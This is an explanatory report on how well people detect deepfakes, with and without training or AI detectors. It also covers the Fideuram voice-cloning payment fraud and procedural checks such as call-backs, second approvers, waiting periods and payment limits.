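A perfect score is a very strict standard. On a ten-item test, someone who is right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting every item right, so about two in three people with that high level of skill would fail. The chance is about 0.6% for someone who is right 60% of the time, and about 0.1% for someone who tosses a coin.

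The figure also depends on the length of the test. With 20 items, only 12% of people who are right 90% of the time would get a perfect score. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people have some skill, and an even worse guide to how often a typical person is right.

### Warnings, rewards and feedback

Motivating people to try harder does little. Köbis and colleagues divided their 210 participants into three groups. One group read a text about the harm deepfakes can do, another could win £3 for a correct answer, and a control group got neither. The groups averaged 9.3, 9.2 and 9.1 correct answers out of 16 videos. All three leaned towards answering "real", doing so for 67% of the videos even though they knew half were fake.

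The text and the money might still help people who are bored or in a hurry. More than three-quarters of the participants described themselves as highly motivated, which left little room for improvement. But the result suggests that a bank cannot solve the problem with posters and bonuses if its staff are already paying attention. Warning labels may not be enough either. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, labels on videos did not enable people to look closer and find the irregularities for themselves.

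Telling people the right answer has a modest effect. In the experiment by Hashmi and colleagues, participants learned after each video whether it was real or fake. They then judged the same 40 videos again in a new order.

| Collection | Round | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | First | 63% | 51% | 24% |
| FakeAVCeleb | Second | 68% | 61% | 25% |
| DFDC | First | 60% | 47% | 28% |
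| DFDC | Second | 68% | 61% | 25% |

Participants caught more fakes without labelling more genuine videos as fake. On these averages, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 on the first collection and from 0.51 to 0.96 on the second. Response bias (c) fell from about 0.33 to 0.19 on the first and from 0.34 to 0.19 on the second, so people also became more willing to answer "fake".

The gain in sensitivity may only reflect memory, because participants had already seen the answer to every video. Yet they remembered or used strikingly little of what they had seen. They still got about a third of the videos wrong in the second round, including about a fifth of those they had got right in the first. The experiment didn't test them on new videos, so it can't show whether feedback teaches people to recognise fakes in general. Feedback in fraud work is also slower and less complete than in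 the experiment.

### Teaching people where to look

Training that points out specific flaws has had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. In one, a short tutorial with feedback after every answer raised accuracy by about ten points. In the other, three kinds of training produced no statistically significant improvement over a control group.

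Gray and colleagues used fake faces from the later StyleGAN3 and trained participants for about five minutes. Participants saw six fake faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then practised on ten faces with feedback and looked at the six examples again. Separate groups took the test with and without training.

| Group | Catch rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
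|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary volunteers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Catch rates were higher with training in both groups, but only the trained super-recognisers could tell fake faces from real ones with any reliability, and even they flagged more than a third of the genuine faces. Without training, the other volunteers had a negative d′, which means that the fake faces looked more real to them than the real ones did. Training removed this illusion and their bias towards answering "real", but left them at chance. Their average d′ and c imply that, with training, they wrongly flagged roughly half of the genuine faces and caught about the same proportion of the fakes.

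A second test showed that some of the improvement came from a better ability to tell real faces from fake ones. Participants saw a real and a fake face side by side and had to pick the fake, so answering "fake" more often could not raise their scores. Ordinary volunteers scored 42% without training and 48% with it, and super-recognisers scored 54% and 64%. Training also made people slower. On single faces, ordinary volunteers took 3.0 seconds instead of 1.6, and super-recognisers took 4.3 instead of 2.2. These delays are short enough for a bank to accept if accuracy improves.

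The largest of these training experiments compared general advice with advice about one particular generator. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, assigned each of 524 people to fakes from one of five generators. The general course was a five-minute video and ten practice questions that covered all five. The specific course was a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions about the generator on which the person would be tested. These are the results for single images:

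| Generator | General course: before and after | Specific course: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

Average accuracy across all participants rose from about 72% to 75% with the general course and from 73% to 84% with the specific one. The specific course was clearly better for the two newest generators, but the differences between the courses for the three older ones could be due to chance.

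Both courses usually raised the catch rate, but after the general course, people also wrongly flagged more real photos in the groups tested with StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. The researchers detected no such increase after the specific course, so its gains came mainly from people getting better at telling real photos from fake ones. The side-by-side test supports this, since people who took the specific course on StyleGAN3 improved from 67% to 89%.

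The newest fakes in this experiment were among the easiest to recognise, unlike in the video experiment by Hasan and colleagues. Guo and colleagues suggest that the images from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 looked too polished, which people notice without help, whereas the flaws in StyleGAN images are small and local. The researchers used the images as generated, but a fraudster could ask the software for a dull, badly lit passport photo.

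The effect of the training lasted for at least five months. When 342 of the participants took the test again after that time, without any reminder, their accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. They did about as well on 20 new images from the same generator. People who had found the course useful may have been more likely to return, but a course that takes a few minutes and works for months would be easy to repeat.

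After the specific course, accuracy improved and confidence rose from 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5. Confidence hardly changed after the general course. Yet 90% of all participants thought the training had made them better at the task, even though one of the ten groups got seven points worse on single images and another barely changed. Employers should therefore test their staff after a course instead of asking them whether it helped.

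### Fakes that the training did not cover

A bank does not know which generator will make the next fake, so it cannot choose the matching course in advance. It needs training that carries over to generators its staff have never seen, which none of these experiments tested. Hashmi and colleagues reused the same videos. Guo and colleagues always tested people on a generator that their course had covered, including when they showed them new images five months later.

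The gains may well shrink. The general course made people worse at judging images in the Stable Diffusion group, perhaps because they looked for flaws that other generators produce and thought they saw them in real photos. Gray and colleagues also note that their method depends on visible flaws. They cite earlier work on morphed photos, which blend two faces so that two people can use one passport. Training helped with those only if the blending left obvious traces, such as a blurred hairline.

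Even after successful training, most flagged photos could still be genuine if fakes are rare. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 identity photos are fake. Gray's trained super-recognisers would catch 64 of them but also flag around 3,600 genuine customers, so fewer than 2% of their flags would be right. The best group in Guo's experiment was 97.4% accurate. If it were equally accurate on real and fake photos, it would catch 97 fakes and flag 257 genuine customers, so about 27% of its flags would be right. The true share would be lower, because after training every group made more mistakes on real photos than on fakes.

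## What happens when people are given a deepfake detector

If staff still miss fakes and flag too many genuine customers after training, a bank can give them a deepfake detector, software that estimates how likely an item is to be fake. Volunteers with an accurate detector usually do better than they do alone, but far worse than if they had accepted all its verdicts. When the detector is wrong, they can do worse than they would have without it.

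### From a score to an answer

Most detectors are neural networks trained on examples of real and fake media. The network estimates the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a picture or video is fake. The screen may show this number or only a verdict, such as "fake" for anything from 50% upwards. It may also show a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the estimate, or a written rationale. The person then decides whether the item is real or fake.

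In some experiments, people answer first, then see the detector's output and can change their answer, so researchers can count every change. In others, people see the output from the start, and researchers can measure its effect only by comparing these people's answers with those of people who had no help.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, used a common type of heatmap called a class activation map. Near the end of its calculation, the network holds many small grids of numbers. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. The software multiplies each grid by a weight, which reflects how much that pattern counts towards the answer, and adds the grids together:

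heat at a point = Σ (weight of pattern × strength of pattern at that point)

It then stretches the result to the size of the picture and lays it over the face, with red for the areas that counted most and blue for those that counted least.

A red patch over the mouth in a heatmap means the mouth had a large influence on the verdict. It does not show what the network responded to there, or whether anything is wrong with the mouth. Genuine faces get red patches too. The heatmap comes from the same network as the verdict, so it can't independently confirm it. If the network has learned to treat harmless blur as a sign of forgery, the heatmap will highlight the blur, and the reviewer has to recognise that blur is a poor reason to suspect a fake.

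### Ignoring a good detector

Boyd and colleagues asked 1,260 online volunteers to judge whether faces were real or fake, first 18 unaided and then 18 more with a detector's help. Two-thirds of the faces were fake. Unaided, the volunteers correctly judged 66% of the real faces and 52% of the fakes, or about 56% overall. In the second round they saw the detector's verdict, a heatmap or both. The verdict alone made people more accurate, but the heatmap alone did not, understandably, since a heatmap without a verdict doesn't show which answer it supports. Volunteers who learned the detector's accuracy agreed with it more often and did better.

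The improvement was small. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, report that people in Boyd's experiment reached only 63% with a model that was 90% accurate. Accepting every verdict would have given them 90%. A result of 63% is what one would expect if people had accepted the verdict for about a fifth of the faces and judged the rest as they did alone:

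(20% × 90%) + (80% × 56%) ≈ 63%

People were similarly reluctant to change their answers in an experiment by Groh and colleagues, which Josephs and colleagues also describe. Participants judged a video, saw a model's estimate and could then revise their answer. They adjusted it 24% of the time and switched between "real" and "fake" only 12% of the time. Their caution was more reasonable here, because the model was only 65% accurate on a set of test videos.

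Seeing the verdicts did little to change what people noticed in those videos. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, reanalysed the data using seven features that people had labelled by hand, such as blur, darkness and a flickering face. For each feature, they calculated how much an ideal decision-maker who already knew the participants' answers would gain by also knowing whether the feature was present. A large gain means that participants had failed to use the feature. The flickering face gave the largest gain over people's unaided answers and the smallest over the model's, so the model was using a clue that people mostly missed. People who saw the model's estimates still left much of that clue unused, so a verdict without an explanation can correct a reviewer's answer without teaching them what to look for in the next case.

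Josephs and colleagues tested how far people would follow a detector that was always right. Their 298 participants rated 60 silent videos, half of them fake, then saw the "model's guess" and could revise their rating. For some, the guess was a written sentence. Others saw the video again. If it was fake, software had exaggerated its flaws so that the face rippled and warped, while genuine videos were unchanged. In their final ratings, people who saw the exaggerated flaws still caught only 64% of the fakes. Those given the sentence did worse on fakes of medium and high difficulty, mainly because they revised their answers less often.

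Overconfidence was part of the problem. Participants who were more confident at the start revised their answers less often (a correlation of −0.39, after allowing for accuracy). Their initial accuracy made no difference to how often they revised, so the people who ignored the detector were no more accurate on their own than those who used it.

### Making the flaws visible

The exaggerated flaws worked much better when people did not have to commit to an answer first. In another experiment, Josephs and colleagues divided 913 people into ten groups. Five groups watched ordinary deepfakes mixed with genuine clips, each group under a different viewing condition. The other five watched under the same five conditions, but with the flaws in every fake exaggerated.

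| Viewing conditions | Ordinary fakes caught | Exaggerated fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit, half the clips fake | 73% | 95% |
| Only a fifth of the clips fake | 55% | 95% |
| Two-second clips | 65% | 94% |
| Counting numbers while watching | 67% | 93% |
| Blurred, compressed video | 66% | 93% |

The second row matters most for a review queue. When fakes were rarer, people were more inclined to answer "real" and missed far more of them, even though they could still tell real from fake about as well. Exaggerating the flaws removed almost all of this effect.

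Participants in this experiment also learned after every clip whether they had been right, so they could quickly work out that a rippling face meant a fake. Participants in the experiment where only 64% were caught had no such feedback, which may explain much of the difference.

Neither experiment showed what happens when the software is wrong, because the researchers never distorted a genuine video. In real use, the software would mistake some genuine customers for fakes and warp their faces. Reviewers will find it harder to doubt a visibly rippling face than a sentence calling the customer fake, because the ripple looks like evidence even though the software added it. This helps when the software is right but is dangerous when it flags a genuine customer.

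### When the detector is wrong

For the master's thesis *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making* at Brno University of Technology, Brna (2025) asked 204 participants, mostly young men, to judge 60 faces each, half of them fake. One group had no help, another saw a deepfake detector's score as a percentage, and a third saw the score and a heatmap. Brna chose the pictures so that the detector was wrong about half of them. The table gives the median participant's accuracy.

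| | No help | Score | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Detector wrong | 60% | 52% | 57% |

The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was about 65% to 67% in all three groups. When the detector was wrong, people who saw only the score did clearly worse than people with no help.

The evidence only weakly supports Brna's conclusion that heatmaps reduce this harm. When the scores were wrong, the heatmap group was not significantly less accurate than the group without help, but it was not significantly more accurate than the score-only group either (p = 0.17). The rate of corrective overrides did not differ significantly between the two groups that saw the score. The heatmap group did better on a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).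 Its members also said they relied on the detector more than the score-only group did, and most often rated the heatmap "slightly" helpful.

A detector that is wrong half the time is useful for testing whether people can resist wrong scores, but a bank would not buy one. Brna's detectors were right about 92% of the time on ordinary test pictures. If people responded to right and wrong scores as they did in the experiment, seeing the score would raise their overall accuracy from about 71% to 76%, but lower it on the 8% of pictures the detector gets wrong. Accepting every verdict would give 92% accuracy. These figures are rough, and people might trust a better detector more, which would help them on most pictures and hurt them more on the rest.

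Reviewers can therefore become more accurate overall but less useful as a check on the detector. Suppose a detector is right about 80 of 100 photos. Without explanations, reviewers agree with 50 of its right verdicts and override 12 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 62 photos right. With explanations, they agree with 60 right verdicts but override only 8 wrong ones. Their total rises to 68, but they catch a third fewer of the detector's mistakes.

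A similar effect may explain the results of *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), an online experiment with a representative sample of 381 UK residents. Visual explanations made people significantly more accurate at judging faces and increased their trust in the detector, but did not improve appropriate reliance. Participants often followed the detector's advice when it was wrong and rejected it when it was right. Unlike Brna's heatmaps, these explanations improved overall accuracy, but neither experiment gives firm evidence that showing people which parts of an image influenced the detector helps them tell its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

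### What people believe about the detector

People also respond to what they have been told about a detector, whether or not its verdicts match. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 390 of the 400 Americans they recruited. Each participant judged 32 faces with one sham detector and 32 with another. The researchers said that one wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%, but both sets of verdicts were wrong half the time. Half the participants first read two accounts of harm from AI-generated images.

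| Participants | Stated false alarm rate | Followed "fake" verdicts | Followed "real" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing beforehand | 3% | 59% | 67% |
| Read nothing beforehand | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| Read about harms | 3% | 57% | 70% |
| Read about harms | 30% | 63% | 72% |

Participants who had read nothing were understandably warier of "fake" verdicts from the detector with more false alarms, but they also trusted its "real" verdicts more. They may have assumed that a detector that raised more false alarms would rarely miss a fake, although the researchers had told them nothing about missed fakes. Bank staff could make the same mistake if the bank tells them only one of a detector's two error rates.

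Participants who had read about the harms were more willing to accept a "fake" verdict from the detector with more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sense of danger made them prefer caution. However, the two groups reported about the same perceived risk at the end (4.8 and 4.9 out of 7), so the reason remains unclear.

In every row, people followed "real" verdicts more often than "fake" ones, which fits their general tendency to answer "real". In an identity check, following a wrong "real" verdict is the more harmful mistake because it lets an impostor open an account. Trust scores were low for both detectors (3.8 and 3.6 out of 7) and did not predict which detector's verdicts people followed.

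### Explanations in sentences

A written explanation can give a reason that a heatmap can't, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way. The best evidence on how explanations like this affect decisions comes from research on news articles, not deepfakes. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to judge eight articles before and after seeing a simulated system's rating. The system was right about six articles and wrong about two. Participants saw the rating alone, with highlighted passages, or with a short written explanation.

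Across all versions, the online workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the system's 75%. They followed some of its good advice but still used their own judgement. The journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%. With written explanations, the online workers did about as well as the journalists, but only ten journalists saw that version, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Both groups, especially the journalists, agreed less with the system when it was wrong. But explanations also increased trust, and Schmitt and colleagues warn that they can lead online workers to trust wrong ratings blindly. The test was fairly easy. The two wrongly rated articles were clearly true or clearly false, which made the errors easier to notice, and people had written the explanations to represent what an ideal system might produce. The journalists are the only professionals in these experiments,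 and checking news stories differs from checking identity photos or payments.

Research on written rationales for deepfakes has mostly measured whether people like them:

- In *XPlainVerse* (2026), which presents a large collection of images with explanations, raters preferred the collection's more complex explanations to ones written by people by 62% to 30%.
- *LayLens* (2025) describes a tool that simplifies technical explanations. Of 15 people who tried it, 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. All ten images they saw were manipulated, so the trial could not show whether they had become better at telling real from fake.
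- For *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three computer vision experts judged a detector's written descriptions roughly as good as people's. The researchers used only images that the detector had classified correctly.

None of these three evaluations tested what a reviewer most needs to do, which is to recognise a wrong verdict even when its explanation is fluent. In November 2026, Hashmi and colleagues still listed detector probabilities, displays of uncertainty and explanatory feedback among the subjects for future experiments on deepfake videos with sound.

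### Combining answers by formula

An organisation can collect people's answers separately and use a formula to combine them with the detector's, instead of showing people the detector's verdict. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested this with 200 online volunteers and 95 detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. Half the volunteers judged clips from DF40, a standard collection taken from YouTube. The other half judged home videos that people had filmed on their own devices while doing everyday things such as drinking coffee, along with deepfakes of those videos. Each volunteer rated 60 videos without seeing any detector's output.

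The researchers converted every rating to a probability that the video was fake. They then averaged the probabilities within each group, giving more weight to the people or detectors that had been right more often on other videos:

group estimate = Σ (weight × probability) / Σ weights

The final estimate gave the two groups an equal say:

combined estimate = ½ × (people's estimate + detectors' estimate)

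For example, if the people's estimate is 35% and the detectors' is 85%, the combined estimate is 60%, so the formula classifies the video as fake.

| Accuracy | DF40 | Everyday video |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On DF40, people and detectors combined did better than either group alone. On everyday video, adding the detectors did not improve accuracy, because they were little better than guessing. They had been trained on public collections of clips and performed poorly with moving cameras, poor light and partly hidden faces. On these everyday videos, the detectors' average confidence was 82% when they were right and 80% when they were wrong, compared with 90% and 77% for the volunteers, so a bank could not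 have used the detectors' confidence to decide which videos needed human review.

People and detectors tended to make opposite mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues looked at serious errors, defined as estimates more than 70 percentage points from the truth. On everyday video, the people's combined estimate had eight such errors, all fakes rated as real. The detectors' combined estimate had seven, all real videos rated as fake. When the two estimates were combined, there were none.

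The two groups never failed badly on the same video, and the researchers conclude from this that the groups' errors were independent. This is weak evidence, because with eight and seven such failures among 1,000 videos, an overlap would be unlikely even if the errors were somewhat related. Averaging also makes extreme errors rarer by arithmetic alone, since the average is far out only when both estimates are far out or one is almost completely wrong. The higher accuracy on DF40 is better evidence that each group had information the other lacked.

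### Why the order matters

Independence matters because a second opinion helps only if it can differ from the first when the first is wrong. Suppose a detector is wrong about 10% of cases and a reviewer about 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2% of cases (10% × 20%). In the other 8% of cases where the detector is wrong, the reviewer disagrees with it, and someone can investigate.

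If the reviewer instead sees the verdict first and accepts half of the wrong ones without question, both are wrong in those 5% of cases. The reviewer judges the other 5% independently and gets a fifth of them wrong, which adds 1%. Both are now wrong in 6% of cases, three times as many as before, although the reviewer may be just as skilled. Fewer than half of the detector's errors now produce a disagreement.

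This happened in Brna's experiment. People who never saw the score were wrong about 28% of the pictures that the detector got right and 40% of those it got wrong. Their errors were already somewhat related to the detector's, probably because some faces are hard for both. Among people who saw the score, the figures were 22% and 48%. The gap was therefore 26 percentage points instead of 12, so their answers added less information to the detector's. With the heatmap, the gap was 21 points.

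A bank can keep the reviewer's judgement separate by recording it before the verdict appears, as in the experiments where people answered first. The formula can then use this original answer, since an answer revised after seeing the verdict is no longer independent. The gains that Postiglione and colleagues found would be expensive to copy, because their human estimate for each video came from about six people. The bank would also have to choose a sensible weight for the detector. Equal weights worked well on DF40 but did not improve accuracy on everyday video, and a bank can choose better ones only if it knows how often its detector and its reviewers are right about its own customers.

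## Checks that do not depend on recognising a fake

Staff can stop a fraudulent payment without judging whether a voice or face is genuine if they confirm the request through a channel the fraudster does not control. A fraud at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, shows where such checks could help and how they can fail. In February 2026, Fideuram sent about €95 million abroad on the instruction of its chairman, Paolo Molesini. He had received a message in the name of Intesa's chief executive and a call that seemed to come from a lawyer he knew.

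### The Fideuram transfers

The fraud became public that September. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and most Italian reports follow the newspaper Corriere della Sera, which broke the story. Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, summarises a Milan court's decree ordering the seizure of some of the money. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same dates and the same missing sum, which makes that summary more credible. However, the decree comes from an early stage of the investigation, and no trial has tested it.

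In the table, "decree" means the decree as Williams summarises it.

| What happened | Who says so | Check that could have stopped the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February: the chairman gets a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive about an urgent, secret purchase of a foreign bank. The number is not the one he knows. | Decree | Calling the chief executive on the number he knows |
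| A man posing as the lawyer contacts the chairman. | Decree | Calling the lawyer through his firm |
| The man uses a clone of the lawyer's voice on the phone. | Unnamed sources and Corriere | The same call to the firm |
| The false lawyer sends a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions. | Decree | Confirmation by Intesa's chief executive in a secure app |
| Fideuram's head of finance and treasury gets a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive, who tells him to expect the chairman's request. | Decree | Approval by someone the fraudsters have not contacted |
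| 23 February: Fideuram sends €4.98 million to a Portuguese company. | Decree | A waiting period for new payees |
| 24 February: six more transfers go to other Portuguese companies. | Decree | A daily limit on what one person can order |
| 25 February: four transfers, €42.565 million in all, go to a company's account in Hong Kong. | Decree | The waiting period or the daily limit |

The evidence that the voice was cloned is weaker than the evidence that the payments were made, and Reuters mentions no recording of the call. But the checks in the table would work equally well against a human mimic.

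The request was also plausible. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out that nearly €100 million is a normal sum for such a deal, and that Fideuram manages about €450 billion. According to the decree, the chairman noticed the unfamiliar number, but the sender's tone and references convinced him.

Fideuram sent €95 million but recovered part of it. According to the decree, it got back the €42.565 million from Hong Kong, and a further €13.1 million remained blocked at Banco BPI in Portugal. That leaves about €39.5 million missing. Reuters' sources say the authorities recovered about €53 million and €36 million is missing, which leaves some €6 million unexplained. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovered sum at €59 million.

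According to the decree's figures, all the missing money was sent in the first two days, and everything sent on the third day was recovered. Banco BPI warned Fideuram on the third day that the transfers looked suspicious. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) attributes the alarm to Fideuram's internal controls. Both accounts may be right, since Williams describes internal checks after Banco BPI's warning. Neither account mentions anyone recognising a fake voice.

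Reuters' sources say that no Fideuram executive is under investigation. Prosecutors have at least one suspect, but Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that the suspect's name could be false. It is unclear which checks Fideuram's rules required, so the bank may have lacked a check or someone may have skipped one.

### Calling back

In a call-back, the person who receives a request ends the conversation, calls the supposed sender on a number the organisation already held, and asks whether the request is real. Heaton (2026) stresses in *Stop training staff to spot the fake*, an article from a British technology consultancy, that the number must never come from the request itself. Intesa Sanpaolo similarly advises its customers to hang up and contact the bank directly in *truffa fondi da salvare*, a guide to callers who pose as the bank's fraud team.

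Suppose a company receives 1,000 payment requests by phone in a year, one of them from a cloned voice. If staff questioned only callers who sounded fake, and judged voices as well as the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues, the clone would have about a 39% chance of getting through. Staff would also question about 326 genuine callers. Calling back after every request, at five minutes a call, would take about 83 hours a year. The clone would then succeed only if someone skipped the call or the call did not reach the right person.

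A call-back works only if the number in the contact list reaches the real person. A fraudster can get the list changed weeks earlier by sending a message with a new number, or persuade a phone company to move the real person's number to another SIM card. The real person must also be available to answer, which is why fraudsters often claim to be in a meeting or on a flight.

Perhaps more often, people will not call back at all. Someone who feels sure they recognise the voice sees no reason to, and someone who has doubts may be afraid of insulting the boss. Heaton proposes that directors say in writing that they expect staff to hang up and ring back, and that they support anyone who delays a genuine request by doing so.

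Confirmation is useless if the fraudster supplies it. Il Post describes a 2024 case in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25 million. An employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then accepted an invitation to a video call, where a deepfake of the finance chief confirmed the request.

### A second approver

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Heaton recommends this for new payees and changed bank details, with at least one approver who did not receive the original request. If each approver would wrongly accept a particular fraud 20% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it only 4% of the time (20% × 20%). If the second approver always trusts the first, the figure goes back to 20%.

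The fraudsters at Fideuram undermined this independence by preparing the head of finance for the chairman's request, so that when it came, it seemed to confirm what he had already heard. Each man seemed to corroborate the other, although both stories came from the same source. Even without that preparation, a finance director may find it hard to refuse a chairman who says the deal is urgent.

Secrecy also gives both approvers a reason not to consult anyone else. A company can prepare for this by naming someone, perhaps in its compliance department, who must hear about every confidential deal before money leaves. That person should contact the supposed requester directly instead of asking the first approver whether the request is genuine. This takes another person's time on each payment and causes delays when that person is away.

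### Confirmation in an app

An app can replace the call-back. The person named as the requester opens it on a phone the company has already registered to them, proves their identity with a fingerprint or code, sees the payee and amount, and approves or refuses the request. Similarly, when a caller claims to be a customer, a bank can send a prompt to the app on that customer's registered phone.

It matters who receives the prompt. A prompt to Fideuram's chairman would have confirmed only that he wanted to make the payments, which he did. The prompt had to go to Intesa's chief executive, whose authority the fraudsters had falsely claimed, and who would have known nothing about the deal.

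A fraudster with a convincing voice can try to get around the app by ringing the help desk, saying they are locked out and asking to register a new phone, so Heaton recommends confirming such requests through a known channel too. People who approve dozens of prompts a day may also stop reading them. Registering everyone and replacing lost phones costs money, and outsiders such as new suppliers will usually not have the app.

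### Waiting periods and limits

A waiting period gives people time to discover a fraud before the money leaves. A company might hold the first payment to any new payee for two days. At Fideuram this would have kept all the money in the bank until 25 February. But Banco BPI gave its warning after money had arrived there, so a hold would also have delayed the warning. The wait would have helped only if someone had used it, for instance to speak to the real chief executive.

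The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let British banks impose such a wait on a customer's payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. A bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt, but only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and it is liable for any interest or charges the delay causes.

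The regulations permit a delay but do not require one, and they help only if the bank becomes suspicious. They also apply only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom, so a British bank could not have used them to hold transfers like Fideuram's, which went to Portugal and Hong Kong.

Delaying payments is a problem when a genuine deal has a deadline, so a company may exempt urgent ones. But fraudsters nearly always say that their payment is urgent. They can also use the delay to reassure the victim, or to explain why the bank might call and what to answer.

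A limit caps the loss even if everyone involved is deceived. If Fideuram's software had let the chairman order no more than €5 million a day in total, he could have sent at most €15 million over the three days. A limit of €5 million on each payment would have been much weaker, since the fraudsters could have moved the €95 million in 20 payments. The first transfer was just below €5 million, but there is no evidence that Fideuram had a limit at that amount.

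Limits are hard to set for a bank that regularly makes large transfers. If the limit is low, staff will constantly need exceptions and may approve them out of habit. If it is high enough for ordinary business, it won't stop a fraud the size of an ordinary transfer. Exceptions also need their own check, or a fraudster will ask for one.

### How often firms encounter deepfakes

Such attempts appear to be common at large organisations. Heaton cites an *Infosecurity Magazine* report on a survey of 297 senior security leaders, conducted by the research firm Gartner and presented in London in September 2026. Over the previous 12 months, 41% had seen at least one incident with fake audio on a call to staff, and 36% had seen one on a video call. Gartner advised organisations to stop teaching people to "spot the fake" and to make verification normal for important requests.

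*1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) describes a smaller American survey, in which the compliance software company Tandem questioned 85 professionals at banks, credit unions and similar firms. A quarter knew of a deepfake incident at their organisation, 21% were unsure, and only 8% were highly confident that their staff could identify AI-generated scams. Even if the 85 were a random sample, the true share with a known incident could plausibly be between about 16% and 34%. Tandem also has a commercial interest in the subject.

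Both surveys count organisations that had at least one incident, which is more likely in larger organisations. If one employee in 20,000 received a deepfake call each year, about 39% of companies with 10,000 staff would see at least one, but only 0.5% of companies with 100 staff. Gartner's 41% is therefore compatible with a small risk to any one employee, and it does not indicate the risk at a small firm.

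Respondents cannot report successful fakes that nobody has discovered, and they may count human impostors or bad phone lines as deepfakes. The percentages also do not show how much money was lost or what stopped the failed attempts.

Italy's financial intelligence unit, the UIF (2026), linked just over 9,000 suspicious transaction reports to fraud in 2021 and more than 30,000 in 2025, but these cover fraud of every kind. Il Giornale describes two further Milan investigations into cloned voices, with payments of about €24 million at one bank and €2 million at another. These investigations confirm that prosecutors do not regard the Fideuram case as a one-off, but three cases are not enough to estimate a rate.

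### Whether the checks reduce losses

No published study appears to measure how much any of these checks reduces losses from deepfakes. Heaton claims that calling back on a known number defeats nearly all such fraud, but offers no data. The argument for calling back is still fairly strong, because the check works the same way however good the fake is, whereas the training experiments tested people only on kinds of fake their course had covered.

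A direct test of call-backs would be difficult because large losses are rare. Suppose 1% of firms lose money to a deepfake each year and call-backs halve that. Researchers would need around 4,700 firms with call-backs and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year. News reports cannot show how often call-backs work, since a company that stops a fraud with a phone call has little reason to announce it.

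A firm can more easily measure whether its staff follow the call-back procedure. It could send them staged requests, some in the name of a director and marked urgent and secret, and count how often they call back. Most of the institutions in Tandem's survey had not yet held even a discussion exercise on responding to a deepfake.

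## What fraud analysts do with scores and explanations

Online merchants cannot call the customer behind every doubtful order, so their analysts decide most of these orders from the details on the screen and the fraud score. Some systems also explain why the score is high or low. In the more realistic of two experiments at one merchant, the score helped professional analysts work faster. Explanations tend to make analysts more confident, but no experiment with professionals has shown that explanations improve their decisions.

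### How software splits a score into reasons

The usual explanation of a fraud score is a feature attribution, which gives each of the model's inputs, or features, a number of points. Many systems calculate these points as Shapley values, using a game theory method for dividing a joint payout fairly among the players who earned it. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the standard software for this, and TreeSHAP is a version for models made of decision trees, like the merchant's.

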